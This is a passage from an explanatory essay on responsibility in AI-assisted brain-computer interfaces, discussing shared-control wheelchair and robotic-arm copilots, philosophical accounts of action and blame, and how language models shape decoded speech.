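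This rule infers a goal from closeness alone. It would infer the wrong goal if someone passed over one block on the way to another, although the blocks were 12 to 14 centimetres apart, which left some room to steer between them. In four of the paralysed man's seven sequences, the team used a stricter rule that also depended on the direction he was steering. Under that rule, the arm twice failed to put down a block at a cross it had reached, and once missed the right block and picked up a wrong one. Each mistake delayed him by about 5 to 18 seconds.

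In trials with a single block, the paralysed man succeeded in none of 32 without the copilot and in 10 of 32 with it. The other three participants went from 25 successes in 80 trials to 63. Yet in the four-block task, the review gives the paralysed man's success rate with the copilot as 93 percent, presumably 26 of 28 blocks over seven sequences. He probably did better in this task because he could pick up a misplaced block and try again, whereas a single-block trial ended as soon as he put the block down anywhere, or after 40 seconds of movement. If so, much of his success came from being able to correct mistakes, including the copilot's. Ana couldn't do this, because a collision can't be undone.

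The participants were also a selected group. Lee and colleagues tested two other people with paraplegia for a day each but did not continue with them, because their EEG didn't change enough when they attempted leg movements. Other mental tasks might have worked for them, but the team did not look for any.

Eduardo Fernández, a bioengineer who was not an author, commented in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025) that the tasks did not simulate daily life. He also wrote that the AI helps "without taking control away from the user", which seems to overstate the user's control of the arm. The man chose roughly where the hand went, but the software controlled when it gripped and let go. Nagarajan (2026), in *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces*, warns that better performance can hide a loss of user control, because an arm that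 reaches its target gets the same score whether the user steered it well or the AI dominated the movement.

### Newer systems ask for less steering

Some systems from 2026 let the user pick a goal and leave more of the movement to the machine. In *An Augmented Reality Brain-Robot Interface for Generalist Robot Arm Manipulation* (Zhang, Dossa and colleagues, 2026), 18 healthy volunteers chose an object by looking at it and triggered an action by imagining a movement. They had the robot use a drawer, operate an oven and help with a drink. An eye tracker picks out the object directly, so the software has less to infer, although people sometimes look at things they don't want.

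*NI-ACT* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads a brief burst of activity from the brain's motor areas once before each grasp and treats it as the goal until the grasp is over. A learned controller then moves the arm, checking its cameras about twice a second. So far the brain activity comes from old recordings of monkeys and the arm is simulated, so no living user has been able to object to a wrong choice. Li and colleagues point out that this matters because a wrong goal stays in force for the whole task, however smoothly the arm moves, whereas an error in continuous steering disturbs one stretch of the movement and the user can correct it.

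They also showed that the brain signal determined the goal. When they kept the scene and the controller the same but swapped in a signal for a different direction, the arm reached for a different object.

One result may complicate accountability. The controller completed 69 percent of grasps when it received the goal as one of seven labels, and 81 percent when it received 128 numbers describing the brain activity. An investigator can read a label such as "up and to the left" and compare it with what the user wanted, but can't do this with the 128 numbers. However, the decoder also produces a label from the same signal, and a manufacturer could store it.

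### User and decoder change each other

People learn to work their devices, and many decoders keep adjusting to their users. The account so far leaves this out by treating the user's command as fixed. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) describes a user controlling a robot at home through muscle signals rather than brain signals. The robot's vision sometimes failed on the user's own belongings. Over several sessions, the user began placing objects where the camera could see them and asking for a "cup with lid" instead of a "cup". The assistance improved, partly because the user had learned its limits.

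Adapting the decoder involves assumptions about what the user meant. *Cortical control of a tablet computer by people with paralysis* describes a common recalibration method, similar to the one in the UCLA study. The software reviews the user's earlier attempts, assumes that at every moment they were trying to move straight to the target, and adjusts the decoder to fit. This assumption is reasonable during calibration, because the target's location is known, but the resulting decoder is partly a product of it.

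When the user and the decoder both adapt, it is hard to say which of them caused an improvement or a new error. The review *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces* reports that completely retraining a decoder every day disrupts the user's learning, and that models of such pairs can become unstable if the user and algorithm learn at badly matched speeds. Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, examined an experiment in which people and a decoder of muscle signals adapted together. He argues that researchers can tell from its data how the pair behaved, but generally not how the person was adapting. Speech interfaces add a further complication because a language model's predictions also shape the output (*From Neurons to Conversation*, 2026).

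So a maker cannot simply say that Ana should have learned to handle the chair. The chair may have been changing while she learned.

### Replaying the log with the copilot off

If the chair recorded Ana's decoded commands, the copilot's commands, α and the sensor data, an investigator can replay the same moments in simulation with α set to 0. In that simulation, the chair goes straight and misses the bystander. The difference between the two runs is what the assistance changed. Nagarajan recommends this kind of comparison for experiments, with the decoded brain signals held constant while the assistance varies.

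If the investigator ran the replay only with α = 0, the copilot would seem solely to blame. The investigator should also run it with α = 1, where the chair again misses the bystander, and run it with the final safety check that the designers could have added. A system that works in series has no α to set, so the investigator has to bypass the planner and send the user's commands straight to the motors.

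The replay is most reliable for the first moments, because Ana's later commands were responses to what the chair was doing. If the chair had gone straight on, she would have sent different ones. So a turn that built up over five seconds is harder to reconstruct than one that took half a second.

Ana's habits can also mislead an investigator. Suppose the chair had been pulling towards doors for weeks at α = 0.3. She could have learned to cancel the pull by steering about 20 degrees to the left whenever she passed one. With the copilot on, she would go exactly where she wanted. A replay with α = 0 would show her hitting the left-hand wall, so it would look as if the copilot had prevented a crash.

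Setting α to 0 also leaves the decoder's mistakes in place. If Ana was trying to stop and the decoder read "forward", the replay would still show a command to go forward. To detect the mistake, an investigator would need the raw brain recording and the version of the decoder running at the time, which an adaptive system may have since overwritten.

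## When a brain-computer interface moves something, is that the user's action?

Replaying the log with the copilot off can show that Ana's chair would have missed the bystander, but it can't show whether turning right was Ana's action. We normally blame people for what they do or fail to do, not for what merely happens to them. If the turn just happened to Ana, any blame she deserves must be for something else, such as deciding to drive the chair.

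Young introduces the topic in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and the Philosophy of Action* with Wittgenstein's question about what raising an arm involves beyond the arm's going up. A BCI user's body stays still while the device moves, so if the user is acting, something other than a bodily movement must make it an action.

### Intentions and deviant causes

Steinert, Bublitz and colleagues (2018), in *Doing Things with Thoughts*, start from philosophy's standard theory of action. On this theory, an event is an action if the agent's mental states cause it in the right way and supply the agent's reasons for it. The most important of these states is usually an intention, which is a commitment to a plan. The plan can be as vague as buying some milk, and the agent doesn't have to keep thinking about it.

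The words "in the right way" exclude cases like this one. A man intends to shoot the sheriff. This makes him so nervous that his finger cramps and pulls the trigger, and the bullet hits the sheriff. His intention caused the shooting, and the result was what he intended, but the cramp fired the gun before he could. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, and on the standard theory the man did not perform the action of shooting the sheriff.

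The theory doesn't require an action to involve muscles. Suppose a user imagines moving a thumb in order to select a red circle on a screen, and the BCI selects it. Steinert and colleagues count the selection as the user's action because the user's intention caused it and explains it. They don't count what a passive BCI does as the user's action, since it monitors the brain and responds without the user intending anything. Wolkenstein and colleagues imagine a wheelchair that stops by itself when it detects that its user is uneasy, though the user might be uneasy about a phone call. They conclude that users can stay autonomous only if it is clear in advance which mental states the device may act on.

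Ana's chair is harder to classify. Her intention produced the signals that kept the chair moving, but she intended to go straight on. One common test for a deviant chain is whether a different intention would have led to a different movement. In the worked example, the prior for the door was so strong that after one reading the copilot would have favoured the door whatever the decoder's output. The start of the turn therefore hardly depended on what Ana wanted.

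A copilot can make the movement a user wants without that movement being much of the user's own action. If Ana had wanted to go to the door, the chair would have set off towards it, but the start of that turn would have depended on her just as little.

### Doing one thing by doing another

Philosophers distinguish basic acts from non-basic ones. Raising an arm is usually a basic act, because people don't do it by doing something else. Driving a car is non-basic, because people do it by turning a wheel and pressing pedals. Steinert and colleagues argue that every action through a BCI is non-basic, because the user must first perform a mental act, such as imagining a movement or attending to a flashing letter. On their view, reaching for a glass is a basic act for most people but a non-basic one for somebody with a brain-controlled arm, even if the movements look identical.

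Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu, in *When Thinking is Doing* (2020), add that somebody catching a ball thinks about the ball, while a BCI user has to think about controlling the device, perhaps by silently repeating "right, right, right". This makes the BCI user's catch more like catching with a net.

That description fits the wheelchair whose users turned right by doing a word-association task. It is less convincing when a user tries to close a paralysed hand and a robotic hand closes, because the user is trying to do much the same thing as anybody else closing a hand. Steinert and colleagues mention a rival theory, from the philosopher Jennifer Hornsby, that every action is an event of trying, whether or not the body moves. On this theory, there is nothing special about BCI actions.

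The distinction also matters less for responsibility than one might expect. Poisoning somebody is a non-basic act, since the poisoner does it by stirring powder into the tea, and nobody thinks this excuses the poisoner. But the extra step creates another point at which things can go wrong after the user has done their part.

### Starting a movement and steering it

Steinert and colleagues think that the standard theory pays too little attention to what the person can do during the movement. They distinguish executory control, the power to start a movement, from guidance control, the power to change it while it is happening. In their view, an event can be an action if the person has either. A user who could only have stopped the movement did not act, although failing to stop it might count as an omission.

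BCI users often have more explicit executory control than other people. Most of us reach for a cup without consciously telling ourselves to, but a user who steers by imagining movements has to make a deliberate mental effort every time. Users also have some guidance control if the device is designed to take a stream of steering commands from them, but none if they only pick a goal, such as the cup, and the device does the rest.

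Engineers would like to spare users this effort by having the BCI predict what they want and start moving before they give a command. Steinert and colleagues point out that such a system might work best for patients because it removes the step that made the movement the patient's action. Ana's copilot removed this step when it turned without a command from her. But she had started the journey, and her steering still had 40 percent of the weight, so she had some guidance control if there was time to use it.

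If a waiter turns to greet somebody and sweeps a glass off the table, the waiter knocked it over, though not on purpose. If somebody jogs the waiter's elbow, we say that the other person knocked it over. Ana's turn resembles the second case, except that she depends on the helper that caused it. Travelling down the corridor was her action, but the turn was at most partly hers.

This doesn't settle whether she is responsible. Steinert and colleagues note that a user might still be negligent in using a BCI at all if the harm was foreseeable. (Criminal codes that define an act as a bodily movement create a separate problem, which belongs with the law.)

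### Sam, Bob and the decision to move

Rainey and colleagues approach the question through responsibility, considering what a person intended, how much control they had and what they knew. In their first example, Standard Sam punches Alex during an argument and immediately says he didn't mean to. We wouldn't accept this, because people have very good control over their arms and know what a punch does. Sam would need an unusual excuse, such as that he had a muscle spasm or that Alex had crept up beside him while he was stretching.

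Bob punches Alex with a robotic arm controlled by a brain-computer interface. To move the arm, Bob has to imagine the movement vividly, and an algorithm then predicts from his brain activity what he wants the arm to do. Bob says he didn't mean to punch Alex, and he might be right. The thought of a punch may have flashed into his mind without his wanting to throw one, as could happen to anybody in a quarrel. The algorithm could also have mistaken some other brain activity for a command.

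Rainey and colleagues use a distinction from the philosopher Joshua Shepherd to explain why this is so hard to rule out. Executive control is setting a goal, such as getting the cup, and implementational control is carrying it out in the circumstances, for example by adjusting the grip to the handle. A BCI with a "smart" arm takes over much of the implementation. If it also predicts the user's goal, it takes over some of the executive control.

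The device can't detect when a goal has turned into a decision to act now. Suppose somebody is reading a paper and means to make coffee at some point. The intention is there for half an hour, and then the reader gets up. Rainey and colleagues call whatever made the reader act at that moment the "I factor", and say nobody knows what it consists of in the brain. A decoder that can't detect it can't reliably distinguish imagining a punch from deciding to throw one. They conclude that there is a limit to how well anyone can control a BCI, however skilled they become.

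Devices may be able to tell intended commands from stray thoughts better than this suggests, because designers don't have to find the brain's own marker of intention. They can agree with the user on an artificial one, such as a mental task that people rarely do by accident. The robot that Douglas and colleagues tested waited for three identical readings in a row, and a stray thought is less likely to last that long. These methods make the device slower, but a user might accept that for an arm that could hit somebody.

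In any case, the missing marker did not cause Ana's collision. She had decided to move, and the decoder correctly read "forward". The problem arose afterwards, when the copilot selected the path.

### Does poor control excuse the user?

Rainey and colleagues list four limits on the use of any particular BCI:

- The device is difficult and slow to master.
- Brain states that trigger it sometimes occur involuntarily.
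- The user's control is only ever partial, because the device's own processing helps to determine the output.
- The results are not always predictable.

These limits seem to make users less responsible for what happens, because users have less control over it. But users know, or ought to know, that their control is partial, and knowingly using something you can't fully control begins to look reckless. Rainey and colleagues compare an untrained driver with a trained one. We can't fairly criticise the untrained driver for choosing the wrong gear, since they know nothing about gears, but we can criticise them for driving at all.

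The driver example also suggests a way to resolve the dispute, because the two judgements are about different moments. Whether the user steered badly depends partly on how much control they had during the collision, and whether they should have set out depends partly on what they knew beforehand. Somebody can be innocent of bad steering and still be to blame for setting out, like Königs's engineer with her untested vehicle. So the dispute is really about when it is acceptable to use a device that might hurt somebody.

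In the blog post *Neuroblame?*, Rainey considers a case in which someone sends a brain-controlled robot out for groceries and controls it so sloppily that it mows down 40 people. Rainey holds the user blameworthy for producing brain activity that was not good enough to steer the robot safely, much as we blame an inattentive driver. But the user didn't have to send a robot for groceries, whereas people often have no choice about using a wheelchair.

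### Nina and Rick

Rainey and colleagues answer the puzzle with two more characters. Necessary Nina has a severe disability and relies on a BCI wheelchair in everyday life. Recreational Rick can walk and uses BCI devices because he enjoys them. Each accidentally drives a wheelchair into a bystander. They argue that Rick is more to blame because he had no need to take the risk.

Nina isn't automatically excused, since her collision could be accidental in several ways. If she saw the bystander but couldn't correct the chair in time, or if the BCI malfunctioned and took the wrong path, Rainey and colleagues think she is blameless. If she didn't think enough about the chance of hitting somebody, she seems responsible, and they suggest software that takes evasive action automatically. They are less sure about her responsibility if she missed the bystander because steering took all her attention,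 and suggest that she may need more training. If Rick kept hitting people, we might stop him from using the chair.

The leniency towards Nina is based on British employment law, which requires employers to make "reasonable adjustments" for disabled workers. Rainey and colleagues extend this idea to how we judge people. If somebody can act in a certain way only through a BCI, we should recognise that they are acting in an environment that doesn't suit them. They compare this to excusing a person with limited mobility who walks slowly in a rushing crowd. The allowance covers accidents but not crimes that somebody commits on purpose through a BCI.

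The comparison with the slow walker is weak, because the walker only delays other people by a few seconds, while Nina has injured somebody. Need doesn't usually entitle people to endanger others. In *Two Problems of Moral Luck for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Miller describes a driver, Jerry, whose car sometimes veers to the right. He can't afford the repair, has no public transport and can't find work nearer home. One evening the car veers and kills a pedestrian. Miller thinks Jerry plausibly deserves punishment for involuntary manslaughter, even though he needed the car.

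If we excuse Nina but not Jerry, need can't be the whole explanation. The size of the risk must matter too, since a wheelchair is much less likely than a car to kill anyone. It must also matter what someone would have to give up to avoid the risk, which for Nina would be independent movement altogether. Reasonable adjustment is more defensible as one consideration among these than as a rule about who is using the device. Rick's position then depends on what he does. If he practises in an empty hall with a friend at the off switch, he is taking hardly any risk, and he might deserve less blame for a freak accident than Nina would for an ordinary one if she were careless.

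In *BCI Mediated Action and Responsibility*, a commentary on the paper, Dasgupta, Versalovic and colleagues question the distinction between recreation and necessity. The distinction does blur quickly. Suppose Nina takes her wheelchair to a football match. She needs the chair to get there, but she doesn't need to go. Rainey and colleagues define use as necessary if the person could not act in the given way without it, so her use of the chair would count as necessary. That seems right, because people who can walk don't have to justify going to a football match.

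Vukov and Rempala (2020), in *BCI-Mediated Action, Blame, and Responsibility*, suggest starting from how much blame would be proportionate, because this is easier to judge than how much control somebody had. They agree that need counts in Nina's favour and add other factors. Nina has presumably had weeks of training, while Rick may have had none. We might blame Nina more if the person whose ankle she sprained was a marathon runner with a race the next day, and less if she was remorseful rather than flippant.

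Some of these factors are better guides to responsibility than others. Training is evidence of care, but it also raises what we can expect of someone, as with the trained driver and the gears. Remorse affects how we should treat Nina afterwards, but it can't change how well she was driving before she hit anyone. The marathon runner's race was pure luck from Nina's point of view. Vukov and Rempala say only that more blame is a sign of more responsibility, not a guarantee of it. But when the extra blame comes from luck or remorse, it isn't clear that it is even a sign.

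### When the device acts on a plan

Miller's own reply to Rainey and colleagues is about luck. In one easy case, Paul, who has prosthetic arms controlled by a BCI, is bored in a faculty meeting and finds himself imagining throwing a glass of water in a colleague's face. The BCI decodes this as a command, and his prosthetic arm throws the water. Miller thinks Paul is blameless because he didn't choose to imagine it, and the same would apply to Bob if he hadn't chosen to imagine the punch.

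A harder case first appeared in Miller's commentary, *BCI-Mediated Behavior, Moral Luck, and Punishment*. Terry is on top of a skyscraper with a business rival, Gary. He plans to push Gary off at a later date, then has a crisis of conscience and drops the plan. Barry forms the same plan and would have dropped it too, but a BCI controls his prosthetic arms. The device misreads his plan as a command to act immediately, and the arms push Gary to his death.

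Miller says the push was not Barry's action, because the causal chain from his plan to the movement was deviant. But Barry formed the plan voluntarily, and he had learned in training that BCIs can make this mistake. Is he to blame for the death, when the only difference between him and Terry is a device he can't do without?

The commentary left this open. In the later paper, Miller argues that Barry is to blame for the plan but not for the death. Barry could have foreseen the push, but it was unreasonable to expect him to, because he would have had to check every passing intention in case the device acted on it. Miller cites focus groups in which prospective users of a BCI for spelling worried about fatigue and said that a barking dog or a noisy ice maker could break their concentration. Like Rainey and colleagues, he would expect more of recreational users, who only have to be this careful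 for a short time.

One could reply that Barry only had to check his plans to kill people. Miller answers with milder cases, such as Carrie, whose prosthetic hand submits a fraudulent tax return while she is still putting it off. If users had to watch for plans like this as well, the list would soon become unmanageable. But this shows only that we can't demand vigilance about every kind of wrong. We could still demand it about the gravest kinds, which most people rarely plan, so the argument seems to excuse Carrie better than Barry.

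Ana is in a much better position than either of them, because there was nothing wrong with what she intended. If her chair had pulled towards doors before, we might ask her only to slow down when somebody was standing near a door, not to watch her thoughts.

### Is the device just a complicated tool?

Grübler (2011), in *Beyond the responsibility gap*, argues that the worry about control starts from a mistake, because even in simple cases we call people responsible without requiring them to control every causal detail. He contrasts a third-person perspective, which describes events, with a first-person perspective, which interprets them. A complete description of a dart throw would include hundreds of muscle contractions that the thrower knows nothing about, but the throw is still the thrower's action.

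This is a good answer to the claim that a decoder removes responsibility merely by doing something the user can't follow. It is less helpful in Ana's case. A dart thrower chooses the target without controlling individual muscle fibres, but Ana's copilot partly determined the direction of her chair, which is comparable to the thrower's choice of target.

Rathkopf (2024), in *Culpability, control, and brain-computer interfaces*, takes a similar view of cases like Bob's. Rathkopf argues that for moral purposes we should treat BCI actions like actions with ordinary, if complex, tools, and that it is confused to require knowing whether the BCI decoded Bob's intention correctly before we can say whether he is culpable. If the head flies off a hammer, we ask what the carpenter was trying to do and whether they knew the head was loose. We could ask the same about Bob and his arm. The decoder's accuracy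 might still matter as evidence, though, since nobody else can see what Bob intended.

Rainey and colleagues also end up treating BCI use mostly as complicated tool use. Steinert and colleagues object to the comparison because people normally direct a tool by moving their bodies, and a BCI user doesn't. Wolkenstein and colleagues say that a BCI is part of the action itself and not a replaceable instrument. A bank that distrusts its credit-rating algorithm can assess an applicant some other way, but a paralysed user who distrusts the decoder may have no other way to act. They see this as a reason to give the user a veto.

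Neither objection seems decisive against Rathkopf, because we can ask what somebody intended and knew even if they didn't move and had no alternative. A better objection is that a brain-computer interface has to infer what its user wants to do, and a tool such as a hammer doesn't. An animal may therefore be a closer comparison than a tool. Wolkenstein and colleagues discuss an analogy with pet owners, who don't always know what their animals will do but are responsible for what results. On this analogy, whether any harm occurs depends on the owner's knowledge, character or other things at least partly under the owner's control. For example, an owner who knows that the dog lunges at cyclists should keep it on a short lead.

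The analogy with a dog that chases bicycles captures Ana's position fairly well, but it leaves out the designers, who chose the copilot's bias towards doors. Elsewhere, Wolkenstein and colleagues do hold developers partly responsible for testing their algorithms and making sure that the inferences are justified. They also recommend audits, in which researchers or regulators run simulations to check how reliable a device is without having to understand its inner workings. An audit that sent Ana's chair past a few doors with people beside them might well have found the problem.

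They are more cautious about having the device explain its decisions to the user afterwards. If its explanations keep sounding sensible, the user may trust the device too much and forget that it makes mistakes. Ana would then be less likely to foresee a wrong turn, and the designers could hardly blame her for relying on reassurance they had built in.

### What Ana did

Driving down the corridor was Ana's action on any of these views. She did not intentionally turn right, and the turn depended too little on her intention to be hers in the way that Sam's punch was his. Of Rainey and colleagues' cases, her accident is closest to the one in which Nina's BCI malfunctions and takes the wrong path, and they find Nina blameless. But "malfunction" isn't quite the right word for Ana's case, because the copilot was doing what its designers had built it to do. Calling the turn a malfunction would make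 the collision look like bad luck for everybody, including the people who set the prior.

How much blame she deserves, if any, depends on what she knew before she entered the corridor. If the chair had never pulled towards a door, she had no reason to expect it, and her need for the chair hardly matters. If it had done so all week, her need excuses her for going out in the chair, but not for passing close to somebody at full speed when she could have slowed down.

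Even if Ana were not to blame, she would probably feel differently from a passer-by who saw the accident. Miller uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's term "agent-regret" for what a lorry driver feels after running over a child through no fault of his own. We would try to console the driver, but we would find it strange if he needed no consoling. Ana was driving when her chair hit somebody, so it would be natural for her to stop and say how sorry she was, without accepting blame.

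## Who is responsible when an AI fills in what a person left unspecified?

Ana can say sorry aloud, but some people with brain implants can't talk and would have to apologise through a device that turns their attempts at speech into text or a synthetic voice. The device's software usually includes a language model, which helps to choose the words by estimating how likely one string of words is compared with another. As a result, the apology may not be quite the one the person was trying to make.

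### How a language model corrects a decoder

When people try to speak, their brains send movement commands to the lips, tongue and jaw, even if the muscles no longer respond. A speech interface records this activity. Its decoder estimates which sounds the person was attempting, and the software then looks for the words that fit best. The rule is the one that Ana's copilot used to guess where she was going:

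P(words | signal) ∝ P(signal | words) × P(words)

P(signal | words) is how likely the recorded activity would be if the person were attempting those words. P(words) comes from the language model, which learned it largely from other people's writing.

Suppose an invented user, Leon, is talking about his brother, and the software has to choose between "I want to hit him" and "I want to hug him". The signal favours "hit" by 0.55 to 0.45, but the language model favours "hug" by 0.8 to 0.2. Multiplying gives 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.11 for "hit" and 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36 for "hug". Scaled to add up to 1, these give "hug" a probability of about 0.77, so the device outputs "hug".

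The language model recovered Leon's sentence from a noisy signal if he meant "hug", but reversed his meaning if he meant "hit". It would have output "hit" only if his signal had favoured that word by more than four to one.

Language models prevent more errors than they cause, because people mostly say likely things. But the errors they cause tend towards what people usually say. These errors are worst for somebody with something unusual to say, and a listener has little reason to question them because the result still sounds like a normal sentence.

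### How much of the sentence comes from the model?

The longest record of everyday use comes from a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) report in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* that he used a speech implant at home for more than 3,800 hours and kept a full-time job. He produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute, compared with about 6 when he typed with a head-controlled mouse. One language model turns the decoded sounds into words as he goes. When he finishes a sentence, a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, helps to choose among candidate versions of it.

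When the researchers gave him sentences to repeat, the latest version of the system got 99.2 percent of the words right. It did less well with his own conversation, where he rated 53 percent of the sentences as exactly right straight away and corrected another 13 percent. The remaining third kept their errors, though he judged most of those sentences mostly correct. One sentence with a wrong word was "thank you and i will have this later", which reads as if it were correct.

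Other experiments suggest how much language models contribute. In *Real-time decoding of full-spectrum Chinese using brain-computer interface*, a simple language model based on runs of three words raised the accuracy of decoded Mandarin characters from 61.5 to 73.1 percent in a small test. An earlier implant gained more from its language model, which cut the median word error rate by 35 percentage points, according to *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026). *Brain2Speech-Net* (2026) describes a system that turns brain activity into sound without choosing words from a dictionary. The system got 47 percent of words wrong in new sentences, while two systems with language models got 21 and 23 percent wrong. The systems also differed in other ways, so the language models may not explain the whole gap.

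The language model's help also varies within a sentence. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) found that, in recordings made without surgery, brain signals helped with verbs, while the language model contributed strongly to function words such as "the" and "if". When the software could combine several recordings of the same word, the best setting gave the language model less weight. Better signals should therefore leave less for the model to fill in.

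The signals from brain implants are improving. A Shanghai team announced in November 2026 that a woman with ALS could communicate in Mandarin at about 80 characters a minute with more than 95 percent accuracy (Inside BCI, *Shanghai team uses a second, tone-reading brain implant to decode Mandarin speech*, 2026). Her second implant picks up the tones that distinguish Mandarin words, so software doesn't have to infer those tones from context. Paradromics announced in September that the first person with its implant had chosen her own words in a live phone call with her grandchildren.

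Some systems produce speech without first producing text. *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that researchers at the University of California, Davis translated a man's brain signals directly into intelligible speech, and that a trained singer who had lost her voice to ALS sang a scale. Direct speech can carry tone and timing that text loses, but the listener hears it before the speaker has had a chance to check it.

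Software can also propose words that the user hasn't attempted. In early BCI spellers, the user picked a few letters and then selected from a list of words that might follow, as *Towards Predictive Communication* explains. Chatbots can now propose the whole reply. Bradford Smith, who has ALS and was the third person to receive a Neuralink implant, has used the chatbot Grok to draft his responses on X. Futurism's *Nonverbal Elon Stan* repeats a worry from MIT Technology Review that this blurs the line between what Smith means to say and what Grok suggests. Neuralink has since built Grok into its interface, according to *В нейроинтерфейс Neuralink встроили чат-бот Grok* (Гоменюк, 2026).

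### Hazy intentions

The hit-or-hug case assumes that Leon had a particular word in mind, but people often don't. Maslen and Rainey (2020), in *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech*, point out that someone can firmly intend to agree with a friend or dispute a point without having planned any of the words. They call these "hazy intentions". The speaker knows roughly what they are trying to do and finds the words by speaking.

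Maslen and Rainey distinguish two kinds of accuracy in speech devices. A device is technically accurate if each stage matches the one before it, from the brain activity through the recording and the decoded mouth movements to the sound. It is semantically accurate if the output matches what the user wanted to say. Engineers can measure technical accuracy. But if the user had only a vague intention, there may be no finished sentence to compare with the output, and so no fact about whether the device was semantically accurate.

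Card and colleagues' accuracy figures show the difficulty. When the man repeated a sentence from a screen, the researchers knew the right answer. At home, they had only his own rating to go by. They had told him to be strict, even about the difference between "cat" and "cats". The system also used the sentences he marked as correct to retrain the decoder. If a user like Leon accepted "hug" when he had been trying to say "hit", the decoder would start learning to read his "hit" as "hug".

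Maslen and Rainey think that speech calls for a different kind of control from movement. Someone who steers a wheelchair across a room usually has a clear goal and doesn't much mind which path the chair takes, so automating the path can help. In speech, the wording is most of what matters. Two ways of turning down an invitation may have the same practical result, but one of them can end a friendship. A speaker can't give the device a finished goal and leave the wording to it, because forming the sentence is how the speaker settles what to say. Maslen and Rainey therefore recommend giving users continuous control over the wording, even if this makes communication slower.

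The contrast is a matter of degree. Ana began to care about the exact curve once somebody was standing on it, and some speech is almost purely practical. Card and colleagues' participant marked as correct a request to turn on the air conditioning, but the person with the remote control would have understood several other wordings equally well. In *The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs*, van Stuijvenberg, Samlal and colleagues (2024) therefore suggest different settings for different occasions. A user might prefer fast speech with a lot of prediction while getting dressed with a carer's help, but might want a slower, more controlled setting to discuss consent to an operation.

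That control is hard to provide. Maslen and Rainey compare speech devices with predictive text on a phone, where the user can see a wrong suggestion, reject it, and decide whether to press "send". Maslen and Rainey expected that continuous synthetic speech would have no such drafting stage, and proposed a veto that would at least let the user stop a sentence partway through. The system that Card and colleagues built does have a drafting stage, because the words appear on a screen and the user decides whether to have them spoken. This adds a pause, since the software alone typically took 1.8 seconds to finalise a sentence, before any corrections.

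Direct voice systems avoid the pause but leave the user without a draft to check. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues point out that users need very fast feedback to steer a sentence as it is spoken, but decoding that fast may require more prediction, which reduces their control over the wording. They also report the opposite view, that language models increase users' control because unaided decoding is still too inaccurate for people to say what they mean. This seems right for the typical sentence, since a man who would otherwise produce six words a minute has not lost control of his speech because software helps him produce 56. But the average gain does not help a person whose "hit" comes out as "hug".

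### Owning words and being responsible for them

Suppose the device says something that Leon never planned, and he likes it. Maslen and Rainey think a machine, like a friend, can take the words out of someone's mouth. On their account, a user owns a piece of synthetic speech if they would endorse its content after thinking it over critically, knowing that the device had influenced it. They might endorse it because it fits their character, meaning their lasting values, beliefs and desires. If it doesn't fit, they would need some other reason that makes sense of the endorsement.

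Ownership in this sense doesn't require the device to reproduce what the user was trying to say, and even a perfect reproduction of a thought doesn't guarantee it. If a device broadcast an intrusive thought word for word, the user could rightly say that it didn't represent them. Ownership also differs from responsibility, which depends on how much control the user had and what they could foresee. Maslen and Rainey conclude that somebody can deserve blame for producing a harmful utterance without deserving blame for its content. If Leon knows that his device sometimes makes up insults and lets it run unchecked at a funeral, he is to blame for letting it run, but not for having a cruel opinion of the dead man, since he has no such opinion.

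This distinction usefully explains why an apology for careless speech differs from an apology for a nasty remark. The weak point is the test of endorsement. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues describe a user who hears a sentence they only roughly intended and decides on reflection to stand by it. Maslen and Rainey anticipated that a device could in effect suggest an opinion that the user then takes for their own, because people partly learn what they think by hearing themselves talk. They therefore ask for critical reflection that takes the device's influence into account. But hardly anyone reflects like that mid-conversation, and the user may not know which words the software supplied.

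Training the language model on a user's own past speech could help. Maslen and Rainey argue that having said and endorsed similar things before can be enough for a user to own a prediction now. Prospective users in a study that van Stuijvenberg and colleagues cite wanted models that would let them sound like themselves, but worried that such a model might reveal too much. A personal model would also bias Leon's sentences toward what he said last year, which is unhelpful if he has changed his mind.

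### A promise, an insult and a confession

Leon's sister asks whether he will help her move house. He tries to say "I'll help if I can", but the device says "I'll help when I can". The sentences differ by one function word, the type of word to which the language model contributed most in the experiment without surgery. Leon is generous and, on reflection, might be happy with the sentence, so by Maslen and Rainey's test he could own it. But approving of the sentence is not the same as committing himself to it, and he was trying to avoid a commitment.

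What he owes his sister depends more on what he let her believe than on whether the words were his, so this case is a question of responsibility rather than ownership. If he saw "when" on the screen and had it spoken anyway, she is entitled to rely on it. If a direct voice system said it before he could react, he should correct it as soon as he can. The longer he leaves it uncorrected while she plans around him, the more it becomes his promise, even though he didn't originally make it.

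The account works better for an insult. Leon's carer arrives late. Leon tries to say "I feel useless", but the device says "You're useless". He doesn't endorse this, so the content isn't his. Whether he was careless is a separate question. Card and colleagues found that fatigue was one of the things that affected accuracy, so a user might learn that the device is unreliable late in the evening and check the screen more often then. If Leon didn't bother to check, he deserves a little blame, but much less than someone who meant the insult.

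Suppose that the word "useless" did cross Leon's mind, and the device spoke it although he hadn't tried to say it. This is like Paul's bored daydream about throwing water over his colleague, and Leon is no more to blame than Paul. The carer may still feel that she has learned something about Leon. Maslen and Rainey note that when someone blurts out a remark in ordinary speech, we tend to assume it reveals something about them, even if they take it back. They leave open whether we should. In Leon's case there is a good reason not to assume the word reveals something, because he never had the chance to keep the thought to himself.

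Suppose a police officer asks Leon what happened with his brother, and the device says "I hit him". A person hearing this confession cares less about whether the words represent Leon than about whether he was trying to say them and whether they are true. Leon might be horrified at himself and still mean it. But if he is tired and unsure of his memory, he could also hear a false confession in his own synthetic voice and come to accept it, so his later endorsement is poor evidence that he was trying to say the words or that they are true.

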